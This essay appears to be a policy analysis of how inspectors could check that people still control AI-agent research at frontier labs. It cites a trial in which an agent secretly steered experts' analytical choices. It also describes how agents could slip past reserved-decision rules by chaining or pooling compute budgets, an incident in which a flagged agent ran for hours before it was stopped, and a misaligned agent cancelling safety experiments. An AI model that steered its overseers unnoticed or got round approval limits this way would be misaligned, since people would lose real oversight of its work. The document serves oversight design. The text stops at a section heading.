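People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption with 50 people who practise causal inference (working out from data whether one thing causes another). Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing whether an advisory service had raised productivity at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended that the cooperative expand the service or end it.

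*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices in the analysis, each with two defensible options, and a fifth decision, the recommendation. Participants could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could use either of two statistical methods to compare farms, cover the whole membership or only the farms enrolled in the service, and weight farms by production or count them equally.

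For each participant and each decision, a coin flip that participants didn't know about determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. If the agent had no influence, participants would have chosen the option it was assigned to favour about half the time. On the four analytical choices, they chose it 86% of the time.

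When a participant had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the participant switched in 60% of cases. More often, the participant had not yet taken a side. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, only the agent had looked into the matter.

Participants later remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify those decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on human decisions, though nobody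 suspected a coin toss. So an inspector can put some trust in a researcher's account of what they chose, but much less in their account of whose idea it was.

Pistillo and colleagues cite the 86% as a reason to doubt that a human signature on a go/no-go decision reflects a human decision. That goes beyond the result, because the 86% covers choices of method. The only go/no-go decision in the trial was the recommendation. The agent's assigned preference shifted participants' recommendations by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), but a trial with 50 participants could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

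However, the choices of method largely determined the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agents' assigned preferences predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Similarly, if an agent in a lab picks the benchmark, the baseline and the size of the test models, it may have largely settled whether a new technique looks worth a large training run before the chief scientist sees the proposal. An inspector who interviewed only the chief scientist would miss the agent's influence.

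The participants also differed from lab researchers. They knew their statistics but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. People working in their own field might push back more. On the other hand, they had one analysis to think about and an hour to do it, which is more attention than many agent-launched runs will get. The agent had orders to take sides, which a lab's agents normally would not. But KIberblick reports that an agent without such orders chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so ordinary agents have preferences too. (The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.)

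The trial doesn't show whether people would approve a bad run, since every option was defensible. Following the agent wasn't foolish, either. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The coin flips did not decide who worked without the agent, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, an agreement that treated every deferral to an agent as a breach would punish some good research practice.

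Chan and colleagues suggest a way of asking that avoids relying on people to bring up the agent themselves. For each high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams, staff would tick whether AI had:

- generated the options that people chose from
- supplied analysis that informed the decision
- drafted the memo
- made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes
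- raised a risk that changed the decision

Staff would also rate how crucial the AI's part was and describe any human oversight of it. A lab could attach the form to its existing sign-off for training runs, so that staff fill it in while they still remember. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations, and an agreement with penalties would give them more reason to. Even so, a researcher who would not think to mention the agent when explaining a run could probably say who drafted the memo if asked.

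### Which decisions stay with people

A reserved decision is one that a lab or an agreement says only a human may take. Pistillo and colleagues, whose November 2026 paper calls these decisions non-delegable, want labs to disclose a list of them. Their candidates include:

- approving a costly pre-training run or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of agents
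- using a saved version of a model as the basis for further development
- pausing development, or shutting down agents or training runs

The labs have not committed to much of this. Their policies leave the biggest decisions to senior staff and committees for now, but don't commit the labs to keeping those decisions with people as agents improve. In its November filing for its stock market listing, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, Anthropic says only that it is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions", without specifying which ones.

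Anthropic has described a simpler division of labour between Claude Code and its users, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how. That works less well for runs, because thousands of medium-sized experiments could count as either kind of decision. They fall between training the next flagship model, which is clearly a decision about what to build, and restarting a crashed test, which is clearly a decision about how. Agents are most likely to launch the medium-sized experiments without asking.

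Pistillo and colleagues would therefore also measure the resources that agents can use without human approval. These include computing power for experiments, access to training runs, and access to evaluation suites, the collections of tests that labs run on their models. They argue that an agent's resources show how much it could do to carry out the decisions its autonomy allows. They draw partly on *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND, which they cite for the view that autonomy helps determine how much oversight a research agent needs.

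A compute budget can let agents get around a list of decisions reserved for people. Suppose a lab requires human approval for every run above 10,000 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour) but lets each agent use 2,000 a week without asking. An agent that trains one model for six weeks, resuming each Monday from the last saved version, will have used 12,000 chip-hours without needing permission. Ten agents that pooled their allowances could use 20,000 in the first week. The lab could deal with the single agent by also requiring approval to build on a saved model. It would have to count what a group of agents can use together to deal with the ten, which Pistillo and colleagues also recommend. An inspector should ask the manager who set the budget whether it applies to an agent, a project or a run, and when anyone last increased it.

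Whether a lab should let only people stop runs is debatable. Under that rule, a harmful run continues until someone gets to it, but letting agents stop runs too would allow a misaligned agent to cancel a safety experiment. A lab might reasonably let agents pause a run but require a person to cancel or resume it.

A list of reserved decisions also doesn't show how carefully people make them. To measure that, Pistillo and colleagues propose slipping deliberately flawed proposals in among the genuine ones and counting how many the approvers reject. American airport security does something similar when it projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. This would fill the gap left by the coin-flip trial, because some proposals would really be bad. It would also help an inspector tell whether an approver who has not refused a run in months has seen only good proposals or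 has stopped reading them, which the approver's own account might not settle. Approvers would probably do better on the test than in everyday practice, as Pistillo and colleagues note, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

They also want labs to describe every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. Staff may know of cases that nobody formally reported, such as a run that somebody found already going and approved because it looked useful.

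### Following one run from proposal to shutdown

For approvals too, the inspector should pick one particular piece of work, in this case a run, and go through it in order:

1. Who or what proposed this run, and what alternatives did you see?
2. When you gave permission, what did you think it covered?
3. Who could have refused, and would they have had to give a reason?
4. What did you read first: the agent's summary, the settings, the code or nothing?
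5. How long did you take, and how many other requests did you approve that day?
6. What did you change, and what would have made you say no?
7. While it was running, who would have noticed a problem, who had the right to stop it and who knew how?
8. Who or what ended it?

The lab's approval system might hold only a name and a time next to the word "approved", even when two researchers reviewed their runs very differently. For example, two researchers might each have approved a run of the web-text filter. One says that the agent proposed three strengths of filter and she asked for a fourth. She spent about twenty minutes on the review, read the settings, saw that some of the test questions were also in the training text, and sent the plan back. The other says that the request came up after lunch with thirty others, the summary looked fine, and he clicked to approve it.

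The approver needs to say how long they spent reviewing a request, even when the system logs when it arrived and when somebody approved it. A five-second gap leaves almost no time for reading, but during a forty-minute gap the approver could have been reading the request or sitting in a meeting before clicking to approve it.

The question about changes and refusals tests whether the approver understood the run. Turner's standard for putting his name to an analysis is that he can explain why the choices fit the question and how other choices might change the conclusions. A researcher who made a real decision about a recent run should be able to explain it in roughly the same way. One who can't may have lacked time, or may have lost some of the skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI systems degrades the abilities that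 oversight requires. Inspectors could ask when the researcher last found a serious mistake in a proposed run and how they spotted it, which would help to show whether they still have those abilities.

Stopping a run can involve several people, so the inspector should establish who does each part. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. The inspector should ask why it took that long. The reviewer may have needed the time to understand what the agent was doing, lacked the authority to stop it, or not known whose run it was.

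Sometimes the researcher whose account launched the run can't answer even the first question, because the run fell within a budget or another agent approved it. The inspector should then take the same questions to whoever set the budget, wrote the reviewer's rules or started the supervising agent. If none of them can say who could have refused the run, probably nobody could have.

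## Habits that leave no trace in the records

An inspector who could read every log, message and line of code at a lab might reasonably skip the interviews. People forget things, and a researcher whose employer could face penalties has a reason to slant their answers, whereas logging systems record events as they happen. An essay in AI Frontiers proposes giving inspectors about as much visibility into a lab as its own chief of information security has. If most AI companies record screens and keystrokes, inspectors could replay much of what happens on a researcher's laptop. A reader could accept nearly all of the essay and still drop the interviews, though it doesn't argue that they are unnecessary.

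Even a perfect record of what happened on a lab's machines would leave out things an inspector needs to know. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to the company's software, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. An inspector could find all 800 fixes in the code history and confirm that the errors fell. But the history would not show whether the engineer read every fix, read twenty of them, or only watched the error rate drop. Any of these might have been sensible, but they would not all satisfy a rule requiring human review.

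### What a complete archive would lack

The largest gap in the records concerns whether anyone read the agent's output, and it is growing. Rewriting half of a program is good evidence that a researcher read it, but people now rewrite much less. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore" and that staff manage groups of agents instead, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. Someone who reads an agent's work carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves the same code history as someone who accepts it unread. A screen recording would help by showing that a file was open for four minutes, but it wouldn't show whether anybody was reading it.

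Transcripts also contain less human writing than they used to. Anthropic (2025) found that the average number of human messages per session in its staff's use of Claude Code fell from 6.2 to 4.1 in six months, while the longest unbroken string of agent actions rose from about 10 to 21. Those figures are more than a year old, and agents have since become much more independent. An inspector trying to work out what a researcher was thinking may have only a few short messages to go on.

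Staff also make some decisions aloud without recording them. Suppose three members of the web-filtering team decide on the way back from lunch that one odd result is probably noise and that nobody needs to repeat the experiment. The archive will contain the odd result but no repeat. An inspector might never notice the missing repeat, and one who did couldn't tell from the archive whether the team had decided against it or forgotten.

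Even a perfectly recorded approval can be ambiguous, because one researcher may click "approve" to mean that they have checked the work and another to mean that they assume someone else has.

Teams also stop following some rules that nobody has repealed. Inspectors can count missing signatures without talking to anyone, but when a rule requires a second person to examine the plan before signing, the team can go on signing long after people have stopped examining anything. New staff usually learn from colleagues which rules still matter. The labs have published nothing about which of their own rules staff no longer follow, so the concern rests on experience from other workplaces.

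### Where the records are enough

Interviews would add little on questions such as how many chips a run used or when it started, because the scheduling system is a much better source than researchers.

OpenAI published an example in September. On August 7, 2026, it placed extra security restrictions on work with its Astra model. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss, so the total hardly changed. Interviews could not have produced those numbers. Staff did help to explain them, through anecdotal reports that researchers had found other uses for the chips freed by the new rules, but an inspector would have guessed this from the allocation data alone.

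Records can also provide clues about attention. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) suggest using transcripts to measure how specific people's instructions are, how often they probe what an agent is doing, and how often and for how long they inspect its output. Most of these measures are untried, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that steady figures would not prove good understanding, nor would changes prove poor understanding. The intervention rates that labs already publish have a similar weakness, because a researcher may step in after finding a mistake in the code or after seeing a final number that looks wrong. Inspectors could best use these clues to choose what to ask about.

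The objection to interviews is getting stronger in one respect, because staff now put questions to AI that they would once have put to colleagues, and an inspector can read the transcripts. One employee told Anthropic in 2025 that 80% to 90% of their questions went to Claude. But another, who depended on their team 80% less than before, said that "the last 20% is crucial and I go and talk to them". If that is typical, the conversations still off the record are the ones most likely to be about what the research should do next.

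### What staff have published about unread work

According to Bodkin and colleagues, no frontier lab has published a measure of how well its staff understand what their agents produce. The best evidence on agent work that staff leave unread therefore comes from individual employees who have chosen to write about it.

The plainest statement comes from Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), he writes that researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take real responsibility for work that models drive. He adds, in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The second remark is better evidence because it describes his own habits, while the first generalises about colleagues in a document he wrote to warn people about AI. He still lists designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments,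 and deciding what to scale up, among the remaining bottlenecks.

The Anthropic employee who had "no idea" what they had been up to was describing days when everything breaks. On days when everything works, they can't help thinking that nothing they do matters, because "everything is automated and better and faster than I ever will be". Anthropic took the remark from an internal discussion, with permission, and presents it as one person's view as of May 2026. The remark suggests that a researcher can lose track of a project for some time before noticing, while the logs look normal, because nothing tests their understanding until there is a fault to explain.

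Both statements fit a process in which people don't expect to read most of the work. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on its third step, "pushing toward 4". On the third step, as Bodkin and colleagues describe it, people manage development by exception, meaning they look at what seems to need attention and let the rest through. On the fourth, agents start most of the other agents. A researcher at such a lab who tells an inspector that they didn't read something may be describing normal procedure and not think of it as a lapse.

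#### One agent reading another's work

Staff now use agents to read some of what other agents produce. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra to read/use the outputs" of the first. The researcher thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, which would make the habit recent. This is one pseudonymous person's impression, but it matches what Selsam reports about himself.

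At Anthropic, a Claude model reviews proposed changes to the codebase before anyone can merge them. Anthropic estimates from a retrospective test that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a substantial benefit, because the company's own engineers had missed those bugs, but the review would still have missed the other two-thirds. The records presumably show that the automated review took place. They are less likely to show whether the engineer then read the change more carefully, read it less carefully or stopped reading such changes altogether.

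#### Approving by habit

In the 2025 interviews at Anthropic, one engineer illustrated how checking fades by comparing Claude Code to Google Maps. At first the engineer used the app only on unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of routes they mostly knew, and eventually for the daily commute. Now, if the app suggests a different way, the engineer takes it and will "just trust that it considered all options". In this account the engineer never decides to stop checking, so an inspector could not find the day it happened.

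Colleagues differed on which work they gave to Claude. One said that throwaway research code "goes straight to Claude", but kept conceptually difficult problems for themselves. Many said they changed what they delegated as models improved, and it has probably shifted further since. Because their answers were not anonymous, they may have described Claude more favorably than they would have in private.

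Bodkin and colleagues examined changes to open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the three quarters to June 2026. Among ordinary contributors' changes with no detected use of AI, the share that another person had formally reviewed held steady at about 80%, but human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate. An inspector who only counted reviews of these changes would have missed that decline. For changes with detected AI use, comments fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate.

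The cause may be a shortage of time as much as a loss of care. Regular contributors who used AI were submitting about three times as much code as in early 2024. At 36% of the comment rate, that comes to about the same number of comments as before, though this calculation is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of changes. It's also possible that newer code contains fewer mistakes, or that automated tools catch the trivial ones before a person looks. Reviewers would know whether they now read less closely, which the data can't show.

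Bodkin and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. Someone who has run a program on cases with known answers has checked something, even without reading the program, and their approval also identifies a person who could have refused. But an inspector should not treat that approval as evidence that anybody understood the program.

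#### Settling direction in conversation

There is less evidence that researchers settle the direction of their work in conversation. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, but it doesn't describe how they do it. One Anthropic engineer said in 2025 that he still met colleagues, shared context and chose directions with them, and about half of those interviewed said that AI had not changed how their team worked together. None of this shows how much of what they discussed was recorded in minutes or messages. Most workplaces record little of such discussion, and AI labs are probably similar.

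If staff direct the research mostly in meetings, the agents' transcripts alone will make human control look weaker than it is. A lab that was complying with a limit on autonomous research might therefore want its staff to describe those meetings in interviews.

### Written procedure and actual work

Safety researchers have studied gaps like these in hospitals, aviation and nuclear power for decades. Erik Hollnagel, one of the best known, distinguishes work-as-imagined, which is what managers and procedure-writers have in mind, from work-as-done, which is what people actually do. He argues that the two always differ because nobody can write a procedure that covers every interruption, shortage and conflicting demand. People adjust as they go, which is why work usually succeeds and also why it sometimes fails.

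On this view, a gap between a lab's written process and its practice isn't necessarily a breach. A researcher who ignores a clumsy review form and asks the one colleague who understands the data may be supervising agents better than the rule requires. An inspector can't judge that without hearing why the researcher did it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues for auditing frontier AI companies, which would give auditors the authority to interview staff to learn how processes work in practice.

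In the 2025 study at Anthropic, most surveyed staff spent less time on tasks when they used Claude, but some spent much more. When Anthropic looked for an explanation, some of those who spent more time said they had to clean up Claude's code and work to understand something they hadn't written. Others spent longer because they could now persist with problems they would once have abandoned, or test their work more thoroughly. Both groups had given much the same answer in the survey, so someone who saw only the numbers might have concluded that Claude had failed them all.

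#### The Challenger launch

The best-known case of this kind involves a signed approval. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued on a conference call with NASA that the launch should wait for warmer weather. NASA officials challenged their reasoning. The company asked for five minutes off the line, took about half an hour, then returned and recommended launching. A vice-president signed a one-page fax confirming the recommendation.

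The fax was written as an engineering assessment, with no mention that the engineers who knew the seals best still opposed the launch. That came out when the people in the room testified to the presidential commission on the accident. They described how the engineers had kept arguing during the break, how a senior manager had told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and how the managers had then made the decision among themselves. An inspector with only the fax would have found a named approver and a technical justification, which is more than many approvals of agent-launched runs are likely to contain.

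The written record was of some use. One engineer had warned of a catastrophe in a memo six months earlier, and an inspector who found it would have known to ask about the seals. But the inspector could not have learned from the memo how a refusal became an approval in half an hour.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying archives and interviewing people for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She first suspected that managers had knowingly broken safety rules, but concluded that they had largely followed them. Boosters had returned from earlier flights with damaged seals. Each time, engineers and managers assessed the damage through the official process and found it acceptable, until damage that would once have alarmed them seemed normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Someone who checked each decision separately against the rules could have passed most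 of them.

Her account also suggests that interviews can miss habits, because people seldom mention what no longer seems unusual to them. A researcher whose team stopped reading its agents' analyses in the spring might honestly be unable to think of any departures from procedure when asked in December. Someone who recently joined or left the team may notice more.

People who write a lab's official documents could also be useful witnesses because they know what they left out. Milmo (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* that David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's releases, quit because he believed the company's "culture is broken". An inspector could do little with such a broad judgement about the company, and would need to ask him for particular occasions, such as a check that somebody skipped or a concern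 that a report omitted.

### What someone who read nothing can report

Suppose a researcher accepted forty files from an agent without opening any of them. The researcher can tell an inspector firsthand that they did this and what they relied on instead, such as a passing test, an agent's summary or a colleague's assurance, but they can't say firsthand what the files contained. If they say the work was only routine cleanup, they are repeating the agent's description of it, even if they believe that description. If a second agent read the first one's output and summarised it for the researcher, their account is another step removed from the files.

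Selsam's statement suggests that this problem extends beyond code, since he writes that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". A researcher may know an experiment's results only from an agent's write-up, and may describe them fluently because the write-up was clear. The inspector therefore needs to find out how the researcher knows each thing before giving weight to it.

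An inspector with full access to the records is much better placed than the researcher to read the forty files and find out what was in them. The researcher could read them too, perhaps the night before the interview, and describe them accurately. But that description would not be evidence of what the researcher had understood when approving the work.

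## Choosing whom to interview among thousands

An inspector can learn about a habit that leaves no trace in the records only by talking to somebody who knows about it, and in a large lab that could mean a dozen people among several thousand. No inspectorate could interview everyone. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares existing arms-control inspectorates with what an AI treaty would need, and reports that about 100 inspectors enforce the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Hiring for AI would be harder, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior machine-learning engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors who can follow a researcher's account of a training run will be in short supply, so it matters whom they interview.

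### Building the list

The sampling frame is the list from which the inspector draws interviewees, so anyone missing from it can't be selected, however the names are drawn. A lab could probably produce three candidate lists in an afternoon: its payroll, the accounts that can launch runs, and the people who have contributed code.

The lab's payroll probably lists every employee, since people complain when they don't get paid. But it leaves out contractors, agency workers, employees of a cloud company that runs the lab's data centre, and anyone who resigned before the lab printed the list. It also includes many cooks and lawyers who have never seen a training run, so a random draw is less efficient.

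The list of accounts that can launch runs is closer to what the inspector needs, and it includes contractors with cluster access. But it leaves out people who make decisions without using the cluster, such as the manager who sets a compute budget. Accounts also don't always correspond to individual people, since a whole team may share one account, and an agent may still be submitting jobs under the name of a researcher who has moved to another project. Labs normally disable accounts when people leave, so the inspector should ask for every account that had launch rights at any time in the past year.

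Of the three, the code history is the best for finding people who have left, because it keeps their names. It misses managers, the people who divide up the chips, and researchers whose experimental scripts nobody merged. Agents now write most of the code, so the name on a change may not be a person's. Bodkin and colleagues deal with this by holding whoever directed a piece of work and accepted its results responsible for it, even if hundreds of agents did it. An inspector would have to trace agents' accounts back to people in the same way.

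Merging the lists solves some of these problems. Suppose one lab's merged list has 4,000 names: 3,600 employees, 310 contractors and 90 people who left during the past year. Mismatches between the original lists are also useful. Someone who can launch runs but isn't on the payroll is probably a contractor, and an account that launches runs but has no owner needs explaining before the interviews start.

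All of this still depends on lists that the lab supplies, a problem that factory auditors also face. Sedex, a membership organisation for companies that buy from one another, runs a widely shared factory audit called SMETA, which checks pay, hours and safety. Under Sedex's *SMETA Minimum Requirements* (2026), auditors choose interviewees both from management's list and from the people they meet while touring the site. They do both because, as Sedex (2017) explained in an older edition of the guidance, choosing only from documents assumes that the documents cover every worker.

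An inspector at a lab could similarly note who sits with a research team, who attends its meetings and who posts in its chat channels, and then check that they are all on the merged list. The meetings and channels matter more than desks, because some staff will work from home or another country.

Inspectors need to make a deliberate effort to include contractors. Sedex's older guidance set the number of interviews with workers on site whom the site didn't employ directly, from one if there was a single such worker to a maximum of 25 if there were 245 or more. On that scale, inspectors would interview 25 of the invented lab's 310 contractors. That seems about right for a lab, where contractors may do much of the work of preparing data and grading models' answers, though it would be too few to find something that only three contractors knew.

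People who have left are harder to reach but often worth the effort. They no longer depend on the lab for a promotion, but they may own its shares, be bound by a confidentiality agreement or work for a competitor. An agreement between governments would have to settle whether inspectors could call them for interview. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that test whether a team understands its own work, and these largely don't rely on people who have left. Auditors confirm from past evidence that the person who left was responsible for the work, and anyone who continues building on it has a fixed period, perhaps two months for an important system, to show that they understand it. This is a sensible way to find out whether anybody understands the system now, but a successor can't tell an inspector what somebody read before approving a run last March.

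### Which role knows which facts

The merged list shows who works at the lab but not what each person could have seen. The table sets out what people in five roles would normally know from their own work and what they would probably have only heard from others.

| Role | Knows firsthand | Usually knows only from others |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | What they asked agents to do, what they had decided beforehand, what they read, changed or rejected | Whether other teams work the same way |
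| Infrastructure engineer | How jobs get onto the cluster, which limits the software enforces, which exceptions they added and for whom | Why anybody wanted a particular run |
| Compute allocator | Who asked for chips, what reasons they gave, how large the agents' allowances are and when they last grew | What a team did with its chips |
| Monitoring staff | Which alerts they opened, what they did about them, which kinds of activity no monitor covers | Whether the people running the agent knew about the problem |
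| Manager | Which decisions reached them, what they refused, what they told the team about checking and deadlines | How closely the team reads what agents produce |

Job titles are only a rough guide to these roles, especially at a lab that uses "researcher" as broadly as OpenAI does. The inspector should assign roles by what people do. For most staff, this will be fairly clear from their accounts and a short questionnaire.

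A handful of well-placed people can explain how a process is meant to work. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it drew on interviews with "key employees", written answers and internal documents. If six people allocate a lab's chips, the inspector may as well interview all six.

Choosing interviewees by role works less well for finding out what people do in practice. The engineer who designed the approval form knows what information it requires but not whether researchers read anything before they click. Hundreds of researchers could each describe their own habits, so the inspector still has to choose among them.

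### Ways of picking names

A simple random draw gives everyone on the list the same chance of an interview. The lab can't steer the draw, and no team can complain that the inspector singled it out. The inspector can also use the interviews to estimate how common a practice is across the whole lab. A random draw also protects the people interviewed, since being chosen doesn't suggest that they know anything in particular. But if a practice is rare, nearly every interview will be with someone who has never heard of it.

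Stratified selection divides the list into groups, such as teams or roles, and draws at random within each. This includes people from small groups that a simple random draw would tend to miss. If eight people allocate the lab's chips, a simple random draw of 75 names from 4,000 would miss all eight about 86% of the time. However, the groups usually come from the lab's organisation chart, and a project that the lab would rather not discuss may not appear on it.

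Inspectors can also use the lab's records to choose whom to interview. They might pick the researchers whose agents launched the most runs overnight, or those who approved requests within seconds of receiving them. This is by far the most efficient way to find a rare practice, provided that the practice leaves some trace in the records. Inspectors learn little about how common the practice is, because they selected people who were likely to engage in it. Labs might also work out which patterns inspectors look for, and avoid those patterns while continuing the practice.

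With referral, the inspector ends each interview by asking who else would know. This can reach people who aren't on any list, including any who have moved to an organisation that the lab didn't declare, and one good interview may lead to everyone involved. But it is more likely to reach people with many friends at work, and it may be becoming less effective as researchers turn to agents for help instead of to each other. A referral can also expose the person who made it. If only one colleague could have named someone, and the inspector calls that person an hour later, everybody involved will know who talked. Waiting a few days and calling several randomly chosen people in between would help hide the source.

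Lastly, the lab could choose whom inspectors interview. It knows its staff better than any inspector does, and it can avoid pulling people out of urgent work. In the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, the lab decides who attends. The auditors then compare the names with the history of the work, and they can insist on someone who had a material role or disregard someone who had none. This suits those audits because the lab passes if the attendees together understand the work, so it will want to send people who do. But a lab that was hiding a forbidden practice would want to send people who knew nothing about it. Inspectors should therefore accept the lab's suggestions when they want to learn how a system works, and choose for themselves when they want to know whether staff are breaking a rule.

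Most inspectors would combine methods. Bodkin and colleagues would give auditors wide discretion to choose what looks important or risky, but keep some audits random or stratified so that results remain comparable over time.

### How many interviews it takes

Suppose that a share f of the people on the list know firsthand about a practice. A randomly chosen person doesn't know about it with probability 1 − f, and n such people in a row don't know with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The detection probability, P, is the chance that at least one of them does know, so P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Rearranging this gives the number of interviews:

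n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If 5% of staff know about the practice and the inspector wants a 90% chance of finding it, the formula gives −2.303 / −0.0513 = 44.9, which rounds up to 45 interviews.

Bodkin and colleagues publish a table that uses the same formula. In their version, f is the share of research contributions that would fail an audit of understanding, and n is the number of audits. The rows for 25%, 10% and 5% below are theirs, and the other two are calculated from it.

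| Share that know (or would fail) | 50% detection | 90% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.3% | 231 | 767 | 1,533 |

Bodkin and colleagues describe 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget, and that many would almost certainly expose a lab where 25% of the work would fail an audit. This is encouraging because they worry mainly about a systematic loss of understanding, which would by definition be common. When failures are rarer, they say, auditors need to look for signs of risk instead of relying on chance.

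An inspector checking a rule against autonomous research may well be looking for something rare. Suppose that twelve of the 4,000 people on the invented lab's list know that agents on one project choose and start their own training runs. That is 0.3%, so the formula gives 767 interviews for a 90% chance of reaching at least one of them. The formula allows for drawing the same person twice, which an inspector wouldn't do, and without repeats 698 interviews are enough. At eight half-hour interviews a day, with time to write each one up, one inspector would need about four months of working days.

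A second formula is easier to use when nobody is drawn twice. If the inspector interviews a fraction q of the list, and k people on it know about the practice, the detection probability is roughly 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. The 698 interviews cover 17.45% of the list, so if 12 people know, the probability is 1 − 0.8255¹², or 90%. For a given number of people who know, the probability therefore depends on the fraction of the list that the inspector interviews, and a shorter list takes fewer interviews to cover a large fraction.

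Records can shorten the list. Suppose the cluster's scheduling system shows that only 200 people have used agents to submit large jobs, and that all twelve are among them. Interviewing 34 of the 200, or 17%, would then give the same 90% chance, and one inspector could do it in a week.

#### When people know but don't say

The arithmetic so far assumes that anyone who knows about the practice will mention it. Some won't, because they are loyal or frightened, because the question didn't bring it to mind, or because they no longer find it unusual. If each person who knows has only a 50% chance of mentioning it, the inspector needs about twice as many interviews: about 70 from the list of 200, or about 1,400 from the full list.

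That calculation assumes that each person decides independently whether to stay silent. If a manager has asked all twelve to keep quiet, they may well all comply or all refuse. If those two outcomes are equally likely, more interviews would hardly help, because even interviewing all twelve would give the inspector only a 50% chance of hearing about the practice. To do better, the inspector would need someone outside the group who had noticed something, such as the engineer who set up the account or a researcher who had recently left the team.

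Refusals cause a similar problem. Sedex gives factory workers the right to refuse an interview and has the auditor replace anyone who does. This keeps the number of interviews up, but the detection probability falls if the people who know something are more likely to refuse. An inspector should record how many people refused and which teams they came from. Five refusals on a team of nine would be a good reason to look at that team's runs.

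#### When the records used for narrowing are incomplete

The reduction from 698 interviews to 34 depends on all twelve being among the 200, which could easily be untrue. For example, six of them might have worked through a shared team account that the scheduling system doesn't link to their names. Only the other six would then be on the short list, and 34 interviews would have a 68% chance of reaching at least one of them, instead of 90%. A 90% chance would require 63 interviews.

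If all twelve had used the shared account, the inspector could interview every one of the 200 and learn nothing. The interviews would look the same as those at a lab with nothing to find. This would be more than bad luck, because interviews are most useful for practices that the records don't capture, and a list built from those records may leave out the very people involved in those practices.

One remedy is to keep some interviews for people who weren't picked from the records. Suppose the inspector has time for 100 interviews and spends 40 on the short list and 60 on a random draw from the other 3,800 people. If the twelve are on the short list, the chance of reaching at least one is about 94%. If they are all off it, the chance is only 17%, but it would be zero without the random draw. The random interviews are much more likely to reach someone who knows about a more widespread habit.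 If 5% of the 3,800 know about something, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 does.

The random interviews can also test the short list. The inspector could ask each of the 60 whether agents have submitted large jobs for them. If three say yes and none of them is on the list of people for whom agents submitted large jobs, that list is seriously incomplete.

Inspectors can also use referrals to test the short list. If interviewees name 50 colleagues who use agents in this way, and 40 of them are on the list, then the list covers perhaps 80% of such people. The real figure is probably lower, because people tend to name prominent colleagues, who are also the most likely to appear in the records.

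### What factory and nuclear inspectors do

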